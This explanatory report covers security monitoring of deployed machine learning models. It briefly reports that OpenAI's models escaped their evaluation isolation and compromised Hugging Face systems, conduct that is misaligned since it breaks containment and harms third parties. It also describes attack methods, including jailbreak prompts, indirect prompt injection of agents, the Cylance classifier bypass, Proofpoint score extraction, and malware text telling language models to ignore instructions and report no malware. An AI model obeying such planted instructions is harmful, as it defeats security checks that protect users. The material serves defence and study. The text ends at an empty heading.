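# How organisations come to monitor deployed machine learning models for attacks

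## What it means to monitor a deployed model for attacks

Security monitoring of a machine learning model means recording its inputs, outputs, users and actions while it is in service, to detect attacks and respond to them. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and it is deployed once customers, employees or other software rely on its answers. Organisations have usually monitored their models for errors and falling accuracy, but they began monitoring them for attacks later, and the practice remains uneven.

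The model is rarely the only thing an attacker can reach. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat it as one component in a larger system of sensors, data stores and software. They argue that for someone who already has access to such a system, ordinary intrusions into its AI part are often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature. Monitoring a model for attacks therefore includes watching accounts, access keys and connected tools as well as the text or images that pass through the model.

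### Two ways of watching a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. It runs on a large language model (a model trained on a lot of text to produce text) that the bank rents from a cloud provider. The chatbot can answer questions about fees, look up balances and freeze a lost card.

The engineer in charge of performance checks whether the model's answers are still right. She compares a sample of conversations with the current fee schedule, tracks response times and failed requests, and looks for changes in what customers ask, since a new mortgage product may bring questions that the bank never tested. She assumes there is no attacker, so when quality drops, she looks for a fault or a change in circumstances. She fixes the problem by updating documents, rewording the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model), or perhaps switching to another version of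 the model.

A security analyst reads many of the same records to find out whether someone is trying to use the chatbot to harm the bank or its customers. She also needs details the engineer can mostly ignore, such as which account, network address and client software sent a request, which key authorised it, and which tools the model called afterwards. If traffic doubles overnight, the engineer treats it as a capacity problem, but the analyst treats it as a possible theft. She can respond by blocking a user, revoking a key or cutting the chatbot off from the card system.

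Good performance monitoring cannot replace the analyst, because some attacks do not affect performance. A thief who runs his own work through the bank's model account, for example, does not change the chatbot's accuracy. Other attacks do affect performance, and Smith and Ingram list slower processing, floods of false positives and degraded accuracy among attackers' current aims. But an engineer who sees those symptoms will probably treat them as a malfunction and restart the system, which will not remove the attacker. The bank's older security tools cannot replace the analyst either. According to TechTarget's *What CISOs should know about AI runtime security*, a guide for chief information security officers, traditional web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website, cannot detect or block malicious prompts.

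Monitoring a model's own conduct for harm that no outsider asked for is a separate practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, as OpenAI recounted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the security advisory firm IANS treated the episode as a failure of response in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The cases that follow are about outside attackers, and they cover a model's conduct only where an outsider has caused it. For example, Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) describes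 an expenses agent (a language model connected to tools that can act as well as answer) that reads a planted instruction in a document and attempts something unrelated to expenses.

### Five attacks and the traces they leave

In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, often with changes too slight for a person to notice. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known image of a school bus that a model labels an ostrich after noise is added. The altered input passes through the model, so a log can contain it, but it looks ordinary there. An attacker with no inside knowledge of the model leaves more evidence in the log, because they have to send a series of slightly different inputs to find where the model's answer changes.

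In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Smith and Ingram describe a road-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a small yellow square. Until that trigger appears, the model behaves normally, and run-time monitoring may find no trace of the attack.

An attacker can copy a model by querying it many times and training a second model on the answers, a method known as extraction or, for language models, distillation. Any one of the queries could come from a customer, so a detector has to analyse the volume and pattern of the whole series.

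**Prompt injection** is text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. An attacker can type it directly into the chat, which people often call a jailbreak when the aim is to get past the model's safety rules, or plant it indirectly in a page, email or file that the model will read. A log of everything the model read will contain the text, sometimes in characters that do not show on a screen, but a log of only what users typed will miss indirect injections. A successful injection may also show up as an odd answer or tool call.

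**Stolen model access**, often called LLMjacking, is the use of another party's model through leaked credentials or an unprotected server. The requests are valid and their content may be unremarkable. The signs of theft are in the account's usage record, which shows unfamiliar IP addresses, new client software, a jump in volume and eventually a higher bill.

The field has not settled on these names. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, a post by a Microsoft employee (anas_hadidi, 2025), uses "evasion" for prompts that get past a generative model's safety mechanisms, treats prompt injection as a type of evasion, and calls copying "functional extraction". *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy gives model poisoning three separate identifiers and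 lists indirect prompt injection twice under different names. The guide itself sorts attacks by technical method into eleven types. It has no entry for stolen access because it covers attacks unique to AI, and a leaked key works much as it does elsewhere in computing. A security team that based its watch list on such a catalogue could overlook stolen keys.

### From a logged request to a response

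Microsoft sells a service called threat protection for AI services that puts most of these ideas into practice, and documents it in enough detail to follow a single alert from start to finish. It is part of Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's cloud security product, and became generally available on 1 May 2025. Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, and a visitor to the website types a message telling the chatbot to forget its rules and play an assistant without restrictions.

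The bank's web application wraps the message in a call to the model. The call reaches the model service from the bank's own server, so an investigator may be unable to tell which customer sent the message or which of the bank's applications carried it. Microsoft therefore lets developers attach the end user's identity, the user's network address and the application's name to each call. These fields are optional, and a call with a misspelled field name still succeeds, so a typing error could go unnoticed until an analyst needs the missing information.

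The message then goes through Prompt Shields, which uses an ensemble of classification models. Prompt Shields is a guardrail, a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Other detections in the service are simpler. Some compare the sender's address or client software with Microsoft's lists of known threats, and others compare current use with past use. Microsoft acknowledges in its reference list, *Alerts for AI services*, that the comparisons with past use have weaknesses: the alert for unusual exposure of sensitive data does not work for a certain period on a new resource, and legitimate requests can set off the alert for changed access patterns.

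The service has two alerts for jailbreak attempts, both of medium severity. One is for attempts that Prompt Shields blocked, and the other is for attempts that it detected but let through, either because of the bank's filter settings or because the classifier had low confidence. The second is more urgent because the hostile text reached the model, which may have followed it.

The alert appears in Defender for Cloud and in the Defender XDR portal, where Microsoft says a security team can view it alongside other alerts and see the full scope of an attack. The portal's readers are the staff of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates an organisation's security alerts. An analyst might find that the address behind the jailbreak also tried to log in to forty customer accounts that morning, and take more seriously a message that had looked like a prank.

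In *Defender for AI services*, a post for Microsoft's customers, Swift (2025) advises the team to respond to an alert with the smallest control that works, such as a stricter filter, a rate limit or narrower access to data. The team should then repeat the same attack to check that the control holds, and add the control to the organisation's standard configuration. The bank can block one visitor if the developers filled in the user's identity, but otherwise it may have to tighten the filter for everybody. For an alert about a changed access pattern that suggests exposure, anas_hadidi recommends replacing the keys.

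A deployed model's defences can block an attack without alerting anyone. In *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*, a March 2026 thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported that he had switched on the protection and sent known jailbreak prompts to his own model. Prompt Shields blocked them, but after several days of testing he had not received a single alert. A moderator told him to check his plan, display filters and possible delays, and added that blocked activity may not always produce an alert, although the product lists one for this event. The thread ends without a diagnosis. This is one customer's account, and the cause may have been a bad setting, but it shows that blocking and alerting are separate functions and that an organisation has to test alerting deliberately. Swift's post includes a notebook for doing so, which safely imitates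 a jailbreak, a phishing link and a suspicious client, much as antivirus engineers test scanners with a harmless standard file.

### What the bank has to switch on, and what it then sees

None of this runs by default. An administrator with the Owner role or equivalent permissions has to turn on the plan for AI services for each Azure subscription, the unit by which customers organise and pay for Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI workloads in Defender for Cloud* rates the effort as low and describes most of the work as confirming which models the plan covers and checking that alerts arrive in Sentinel, Microsoft's system for collecting security records. The bank starts paying after a free trial, which lasts 30 days or until the service has scanned 75 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whichever comes first.

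A second switch, "user prompt evidence", controls whether alerts include evidence. With the plan alone, an alert reports that a jailbreak attempt took place. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* explains that turning on the switch adds the suspicious passages from the prompt or the model's answer, which helps an analyst judge what the user intended. A bank might hesitate to turn it on, because the security team would see fragments of customers' messages about their private affairs. A third switch sends prompts and responses to Purview, Microsoft's data governance product, for audit, classification and legal discovery. Purview needs its own licence.

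The service draws on the text of prompts and answers, the volume of requests over time, calls to tools, administrative operations on the AI resources, and facts about each request, such as address, client software and authentication method. It scans only text, so it would miss an instruction hidden in an uploaded image. It does not cover Azure's government cloud or models in a connected Amazon account.

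The table groups Microsoft's alerts by the five attack classes above, although Microsoft does not. The grouping is based on the attack types in anas_hadidi's post where they fit, and otherwise on Microsoft's descriptions of the alerts.

| Attack | Alerts that bear on it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion of a classifier | None | – |
| Poisoning | The application gives a user a known phishing link | High |
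| Model copying | None by name; an unusual volume of requests may be a sign | Medium |
| Prompt injection | Jailbreak attempt, blocked or let through | Medium |
| | Invisible characters in a prompt | High |
| | Tool call that departs from expected behaviour | Low |
| Stolen model access | Access through the anonymity network Tor, or from an address with a record of attacks | High |
| | Suspicious client software, changed access pattern or unusual volume | Medium |

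Several alerts fall outside these classes. One flags passwords or keys in a model's answer, another flags prompts that probe for the system's instructions, and two flag "wallet attacks", in which someone runs up the owner's bill by flooding a model with requests.

Coverage is most extensive for attacks that resemble those security teams already knew. Their feeds included known bad addresses, odd client software and phishing links long before language models, so Microsoft could apply existing threat intelligence to a new kind of resource. Detecting jailbreaks required a new classifier. anas_hadidi's post defines copying as an attack but assigns it to none of the alerts it lists, although several are labelled only "multiple". Coverage can be incomplete even for familiar signals. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that compares security products with a public catalogue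 of attackers' techniques, rates the service's detection of traffic through chains of relays as "partial"; the relevant alert covers Tor.

### Four degrees of adoption

Firms that say they monitor their models can have very different arrangements in place. A survey with only a yes-or-no question about monitoring will group these arrangements together, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of monitoring.

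1. **No logs.** The organisation keeps no record of what went into the model or came out. The bank learns of an attack from a customer's complaint or an invoice, and cannot reconstruct what happened.
2. **Logs kept.** Records exist, but nothing examines them for attacks. The bank can investigate once something else has raised suspicion, provided that the logs hold the right details and go back far enough.
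3. **Automatic detection.** A rule or classifier examines the traffic and raises alerts. Nobody in particular has the duty to read them.
4. **Detection with a person responsible for responding.** Alerts reach someone whose job is to investigate them, and who has the authority to block a user, revoke a key or take the chatbot offline.

A guardrail alone does not determine an organisation's place on this scale. If a filter stops a jailbreak but keeps no record, the bank does not learn who tried it or how often, and it is still at the first degree.

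The step from the second degree to the third has become easy for anyone whose model runs on a large cloud platform, since the vendor has built the detectors and the customer only turns them on. The last step is harder because it requires analysts who have time to spare and understand what a jailbreak or an anomalous tool call means for the particular chatbot they monitor. They also have to put up with false alarms, which can outnumber real attacks many times over when attacks are rare. Vendors are trying to make this step easier too. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft presented a SOC product that combines detection, record-keeping and case management, with 90 days of built-in data retention in preview (*Ignite 2026*, 2026).

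An organisation can monitor different models to different degrees. The bank may have an analyst on call for jailbreaks of its chatbot, unread logs for the model that scores loan applications, and no monitoring for a prototype set up by the marketing department. An organisation can also lose monitoring it already has. Until July 2026, the Defender plan for AI services also covered agents that customers had built on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI applications. From 1 July, Microsoft required a licence for a different product, Agent 365, to protect those agents, while the older plan went on covering models such as those in Azure OpenAI. *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* (Miller, 2026), written for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, noted that the move raised costs. Customers without the new licence lost threat detection for their agents that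 day. For customers who already used Agent 365, the existing rules that blocked agents' actions in real time stopped doing so on the same date, until an administrator defined them again.

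## Phishing and malware detectors, models built to face attackers

Companies that make spam filters, phishing detectors and malware scanners expected attacks on their models before most other users of machine learning did, because their models exist to stop people who are trying to evade them. A bank may run a loan-scoring model for years before a fraudster takes an interest in it, but a spammer has to get past the spam filter before he can earn anything. He also learns quickly whether he has succeeded by seeing whether his messages draw replies.

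The defender also gets feedback. When a filter misses a phishing message, it reaches a person who may report it. When a scanner misses malware, the customer may find locked files or an intruder on the network, though missed malware isn't always so visible, because spies work hard to hide theirs. A wrongly approved loan, by contrast, looks like any other loan until the borrower stops paying, and even then the default may look like bad luck.

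By the mid-2010s, people in the industry were publicly discussing these detectors' weakness to attack. Klein and Peters (2015), data scientists at the detection software company BluVector, presented the attacker's view in *Defeating Machine Learning* at the Black Hat security conference. One of their slides listed the advantages of machine learning as "unstoppable" and its disadvantages as "none", apparently as a joke about the industry's marketing. They then demonstrated how to defeat such a model and proposed a defence. Several years later, practitioners in other industries still showed little concern about such attacks.

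For makers of detectors, performance monitoring and security monitoring overlap. If a spam filter's accuracy falls, the most likely reason is that spammers have changed their methods, so an engineer who tracks accuracy is also tracking attackers. But the engineer sees only the attacks that reach customers, so she would miss someone studying the model to find a reliable way past it, as researchers did with Cylance's and Proofpoint's models in 2019.

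### Cylance's malware classifier, 2019

Cylance PROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as harmless or malicious. In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to make it classify most malware as harmless. They wanted to test the idea of "pure AI" defence, and they told SearchSecurity, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that they chose Cylance because it was well known and easy to download.

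Cylance's malware detector classified files partly by their strings, the readable text inside a program file. Ashkenazy and Zini found that the model was strongly biased in favour of strings from one video game. SC Media traced this to an allow-list of the game's files, which Cylance's programmers had perhaps added to avoid false positives. According to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that later catalogued the case, a second model could override the main one. The researchers copied strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files. The malware still worked, but the classifier scored it as safe.

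The bypass worked on all ten of the leading malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger set of 384. Cylance disputed that the method was universal and reported a 50 per cent success rate in its own tests. The difference matters little for security. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder judged in CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), that an attacker would need little effort or skill in either case. Ashkenazy and Zini had needed about a week, including writing their blog post.

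Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day the post appeared. The researchers had not warned the company because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. They did keep the game's name to themselves at first, and later gave Cylance the technical details it needed for a fix. On 21 July Cylance announced three changes, which it delivered to customers automatically:

- It added controls to the parser, the component that reads a file, to detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score.
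- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The first change made the product check files for signs that someone had prepared them to deceive the model. Cylance did not say whether the product would also alert an analyst when it detected manipulation.

Cylance described the flaw as fully remediated. Spring and Householder of the CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for tampering. They advised makers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. The fix also took time to reach every product. An update to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), dated 7 September, reported that the bypass still worked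 on Cylance's home edition. It also named the game as Rocket League and released the list of strings.

Better monitoring probably would not have warned Cylance earlier, because the researchers had a copy of the product and could experiment on their own machines, where the company had no logs. Monitoring could have helped only afterwards, if criminals had started using the method and malicious files containing text from a video game had appeared on customers' computers.

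### Proofpoint's email scores, 2019 and 2020

Proofpoint Email Protection filters incoming mail for organisations. In 2019 it wrote its spam scores into each message's headers, technical lines that most readers never see. Customers used them to check the scoring in other systems. At the DerbyCon security conference that year, Pearce and Landers released code for collecting these scores and training a copy of the model on them (*Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, 2019).

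Proofpoint's advice to customers shows how an outsider could obtain the scores. The attacker sends an email to an address that does not exist at the target organisation. If the organisation has not set Proofpoint to reject such mail, the filter scores the message and passes it to another mail server, which sends back a bounce message that includes the scores. By repeating this, the attacker can collect a set of emails and the model's scores for each.

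Pearce and Landers trained a neural network on the words in their emails, ignoring word order, to predict a Proofpoint score called "mlxlogscore". The score usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a third-party copy of the case's entry in MITRE's catalogue. They then searched their network for the most influential words, which they could do without Proofpoint seeing. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among the words in well-scored emails, while "software", "99" and "unsub" appeared in badly scored ones. They used these findings to write malicious emails that scored better on the real system.

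The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published an entry on the problem on 30 March 2020 under a CVE number, which identifies it in the public list of known software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint presented its advisory as a response to this entry and mentioned no earlier contact with the researchers, although it may have heard of the conference talk before the entry was published.

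Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes no change to the model. The company argued that the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting viruses or malware. It added that most customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from old scores would not reproduce it. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, recommended that customers reject mail to invalid recipients, and told them they could also remove the score headers. These are the vendor's claims about its own product. However, the researchers had shown that they could improve one score, and a better score does not guarantee delivery.

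Unlike the work on Cylance, collecting scores through bounces leaves traces on the defender's side. A mail administrator could notice one sender writing to many addresses that don't exist. If the attacker spread the messages over many organisations, each would see only a few, and Proofpoint would be better placed to see the pattern. The advisory recommends closing the leak but does not suggest searching old mail logs for anyone who might already have used it.

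In both cases it was unclear whether a weakness in a model counted as a vulnerability. Skylight Cyber thought it did not, and so skipped the usual warning to the vendor. The CERT Coordination Center issued a vulnerability note for Cylance, but the note lists no CVE number. Proofpoint's model received one, and the US standards agency NIST filed it under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for ordinary programming mistakes that fits a copied model poorly. Vendors could not count on learning of such attacks through the established reporting system.

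### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

Neither pair of researchers needed the gradient-based method that dominates academic work on evasion. A model's gradient measures how much a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's error. In one well-known version of the method, which Smith and Ingram describe, the attacker calculates the gradient and then nudges the input in the direction that increases the error most. Calculating the gradient exactly requires the model's internal parameters, so an attacker without them has to work from a copy or estimate the model's behaviour by querying it many times.

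In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued that this research had lost touch with practice. According to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. On this view, much of the literature has studied attackers who know an unusual amount about the model and use mathematical methods, while defenders mostly face people who try something simple and see whether it works.

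A MITRE (2026) entry on phishing sites appears to describe this study's case. One of the detection system's several components was a model that looked for brand impersonation by visual similarity. If a page looks like a bank's login page but has a different address, it is probably a fake. The attackers altered the logos enough to get past that model. The entry's counts of their tactics are as follows.

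| Tactic | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Image cropped | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
| Another logo used instead | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several forms, using images | 10 |
| Patterns in the background | 8 |
| Login obscured | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, but there may be fewer pages than that, because one page can have a logo that is both blurry and cropped. None of the tactics requires knowledge of machine learning. A person with an image editor could do most of them in a few minutes, and MITRE describes them as cheap, effective and manual.

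This supports the argument that attackers use simple methods, but the sample is biased. These phishing sites were examined because other components of the system caught them when the visual model did not. A page that fooled every component would have passed as harmless and stayed out of the sample unless a victim reported it, so the most skilful attackers are the most likely to be missing. Some tricks are also harder for an analyst to notice. A blurry logo is obvious at a glance, but a faint pattern of altered pixels that an attacker calculated from a gradient may not be.

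The argument doesn't depend on this sample alone, however. Phishers want passwords with little effort, and if cropping a logo is enough to fool a model, they have no reason to do more. The conclusion is therefore convincing for ordinary crime, but weaker for a well-funded attacker with one valuable target. It could change for all attackers if defenders learned to handle the simple tricks.

Later papers rely on the finding but differ on how reassuring it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it when discussing network intrusion detectors, models that look for attacks in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or easily query it, and they cannot freely change the features of network traffic because those features constrain one another. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are therefore blind alterations,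 which require no access to the model or knowledge of it, and that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes up the same objection but still treats evasion as a threat. An attacker without gradients could make random changes to a file, test each version and keep the best one. The paper assumes that this attacker would otherwise follow the same strategy as one who computes gradients. If so, lacking gradients makes the attacker's search less efficient but doesn't make the detector safe.

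For a company deciding what to monitor, where an attacker tests his attempts matters more than whether he uses gradients to improve them. Repeated attempts against the live detector can show up in its logs, but an attacker who works on a private copy leaves no trace there until he sends the finished attack.

### MITRE ATLAS and what its cases count

MITRE maintains ATLAS, the main public record of attacks on AI systems. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, MITRE and Microsoft began it in 2020 under another name, and it became ATLAS in 2021. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, such as gathering information about the target or stealing data. One tactic, "Defense Evasion", covers ways to avoid detection by AI-enabled security software, such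 as malware detectors.

Each case study shows how the techniques fit together in a particular attack. Someone outside MITRE contributed the Cylance case. By October 2021 the collection held 15 cases, and one of the two newest concerned neural networks that detect malware (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 for the autumn 2025 version. CyberDefenders counted 57 in the May 2026 release, and EC-Council gave the same number in August. The total may change often, because MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

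The rise from 33 to 57 cases since 2025 could come from more attacks, more research or a better submission form, so it does not measure growth in attacks. MITRE has made it easier for outsiders to propose cases, and the newer entries are mostly about language models and agents, which attract many researchers.

MITRE labels each case as an "Incident" or an "Exercise", which is more careful than CyberDefenders' description of them all as real attacks on real systems. The Proofpoint case is an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's copy. A 2020 attack by Microsoft's own red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) was also an exercise by any ordinary meaning of the word. The team targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They copied the model through queries, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it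 should have refused.

Between December 2025 and March 2026, MITRE added cases 42 to 54, which consist of 5 incidents and 8 exercises. These 13 cases are too few and too recent to represent the whole catalogue, whose older cases predate agents, but they are enough to show how much the labels leave out.

No outsider is known to have deceived a deployed model in any of the five incidents. In two of them, the attackers used AI themselves. A backdoor called SesameOp received its commands through an OpenAI service, on a system that the intruders had been in for several months. LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities attributed to a Russian state-backed group, used a language model to write its commands. In a third incident, a package that posed as an email service's connector for AI agents used ordinary malicious code to secretly copy users' emails to its author. In the fourth, someone planted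 destructive instructions for an AI agent in an Amazon coding tool, but a syntax error kept them from running.

The fifth example most closely resembles the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint. In June 2025, Check Point Research reported a malware sample, called Skynet, containing a message that told any language model analysing it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message did not work on the models that Check Point tested, and the malware seemed unfinished. Even so, malware writers had begun to target language-model detectors within a few years of their appearance, much as spammers had targeted the earlier generation of detectors.

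Some of the exercises came closer to causing harm than these failed incidents did. In January 2026, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant that later became OpenClaw. Sixteen users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE lists the case as an exercise because he used the access only to warn them, but a criminal could have used the same add-on to take over their computers.

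The ratio of incidents to exercises therefore indicates that researchers supply much of the public evidence in this part of the catalogue, and that an entry there doesn't prove criminals have used the method. The ratio doesn't measure how often attacks happen, because a campaign against thousands of victims counts once, as does a laboratory demonstration. Researchers also want publicity for their attacks, while victims often prefer silence or, if they keep no logs, may have nothing to report.

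ATLAS also rates each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A security team can use the ratings to decide what to watch for first, but they depend on what someone was able to observe. For example, MITRE rates searching journals and conference papers for information about a target as only "Feasible", but any attacker with access to a library could do this without the victim having a record of it.

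## What practitioners told researchers, from the 2020 Microsoft interviews onward

Unlike makers of spam filters and malware scanners, most organisations that use machine learning do not deal with attackers every day. Until 2020, researchers knew very little about whether these organisations protected their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) then reported a Microsoft team's interviews at 28 organisations, and academic groups followed with interviews and questionnaires of their own. "Adversarial machine learning" is the research field's name for attacks on models and the defences against them.

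### The 28 organisations Microsoft interviewed

Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. Twenty-two worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. The sample included no start-ups, and all the organisations had fairly mature machine learning projects. At each one, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, sometimes the same person. One would expect such organisations to be ahead of the average.

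All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Asked whether they secured their machine learning systems, three said yes, 22 said no, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. The 22 also said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives this last figure as 25 of 28, perhaps because it includes the three government bodies, but the detailed results support 22 of 25.

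One security analyst explained the low priority by saying the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Others assumed someone else had dealt with the problem. Most of the organisations built models with the free software libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, and many analysts expected these to be secure against such attacks already. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

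The interviewers also showed each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect it most.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model through queries | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model's answers | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Plants a hidden trigger in the model | 4 |
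| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it (evasion) | 2 |

The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the table contains a small error. The other five attacks received no votes. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and suspended after users had taught it to post abuse. A financial technology company mentioned Tay because it worried that its own system might start giving customers inappropriate recommendations.

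These fears would not have led an organisation directly to security monitoring. Poisoning, the most feared attack, may not show up in run-time logs. Monitoring is better suited to detecting model stealing, but only six organisations chose that attack. The list did not include prompt injection or stolen model access, because few companies were running language models at the time.

### What incident responders lacked

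Incident responders investigate reported attacks and limit the damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues compared what responders have available for attacks on ordinary software and what they would have for attacks on models. This part of the paper does not show how many of the 28 organisations had each problem it describes.

The first gap was in logging, as there was no agreed list of events worth recording for models. An ordinary computer records events such as the start of a new program and sends them to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where analysts search for anything unusual. The researchers recommended that developers of models decide which activities matter most, run the attacks they fear against their own system, and check that each attack leaves traces in the logs. They also wanted the records in a format that a SIEM system could accept, so that analysts would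 not need a separate tool.

Analysts also lacked detection rules for attacks on models. In ordinary security, an analyst who works out how to spot an attack can write the method in a common format called Sigma for other organisations to use. The researchers wanted the same for models. They called machine learning environments "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see what was happening inside them.

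Even after an alert, a responder would have had no plan to follow. When ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) infects a computer, the responder finds the other machines connected to it and takes them off the network. A model is harder to isolate because other systems often depend on its answers and can fail when it is switched off. It was also unclear what evidence to keep. An investigator might need the model file, the queries, the training data or the records of the computer the model ran on, but a customer who rents a model from a cloud provider cannot get all of these.

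Repairing a model after an attack was no easier. Microsoft could suspend Tay, but a company whose model runs on thousands of customers' devices may not be able to do the same. If it retrains the model instead, it needs to check that the new version works as well as the old one and does not have the same weakness. The researchers knew of no clear way to do this.

Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2020. ATLAS is now the public catalogue of attacks that the researchers asked for, and Microsoft's Defender service supplies ready-made detections for hosted language models. But an organisation that runs its own fraud or credit model still has to solve many of the same problems itself.

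### Who was supposed to be watching

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues set out to explain why companies still had so few defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, mostly freelancers found on the hiring platform Upwork, for an average of 80 minutes each. The participants lived on five continents and worked on models for tasks such as forecasting sales, transcribing calls and classifying oil reserves. The job advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting people already interested in the subject.

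Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and all but one had put no defence in place. None monitored models for attacks, though some monitored performance. One compared current data with data from a month earlier, and another waited for the client to report errors. Several did no monitoring at all. Mink and colleagues note that performance checks could reveal some attacks, but only after the harm was done.

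None out of 21 isn't a reliable estimate of how common monitoring was. The participants were younger than the profession as a whole and came largely from one platform. Even in a random sample of 21, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent. The participants also built models rather than defending networks, so colleagues in security may have been monitoring for attacks without their knowledge.

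The interviews show that data scientists and security teams had little to do with each other. A data scientist and manager who worked on models for banking was not very concerned about attacks, because they expected the security team to be the first line of defence. Yet they had never worked on a project with that team and said that the two lived in different worlds. A security team in this position may not know that the model exists, let alone what an attack on it would look like.

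People working on different stages of a model's life were also isolated from one another. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been collected, and one data engineer knew little about the models that would use the data. This matters for poisoning because the attacker tampers with data at one stage and the damage appears at another. Nobody was clearly responsible for the whole process. When Mink and colleagues asked who should defend the model, participants suggested security staff, IT staff, web developers and the company's owner.

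Participants also named practical obstacles, including short projects, expensive specialists, and the loss of accuracy that some defences cause. One participant said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money. Accuracy is a concern with defences that change the model, such as training it on altered inputs. Logging requests and checking them for signs of attack does not change the model's answers. Monitoring still needs staff and money, and one participant estimated that proper protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

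That estimate came from a data scientist working on defence intelligence, who had more experience of attackers than any other participant and was the only one whose assigned work explicitly included attacks on models. The data scientist said the team saw such attacks all the time, while many engineers elsewhere thought of them as a "boogeyman". Even this team's clients rarely asked for protection. The team had to insist on it and convince its data suppliers that the threat was real.

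### How many had seen an attack

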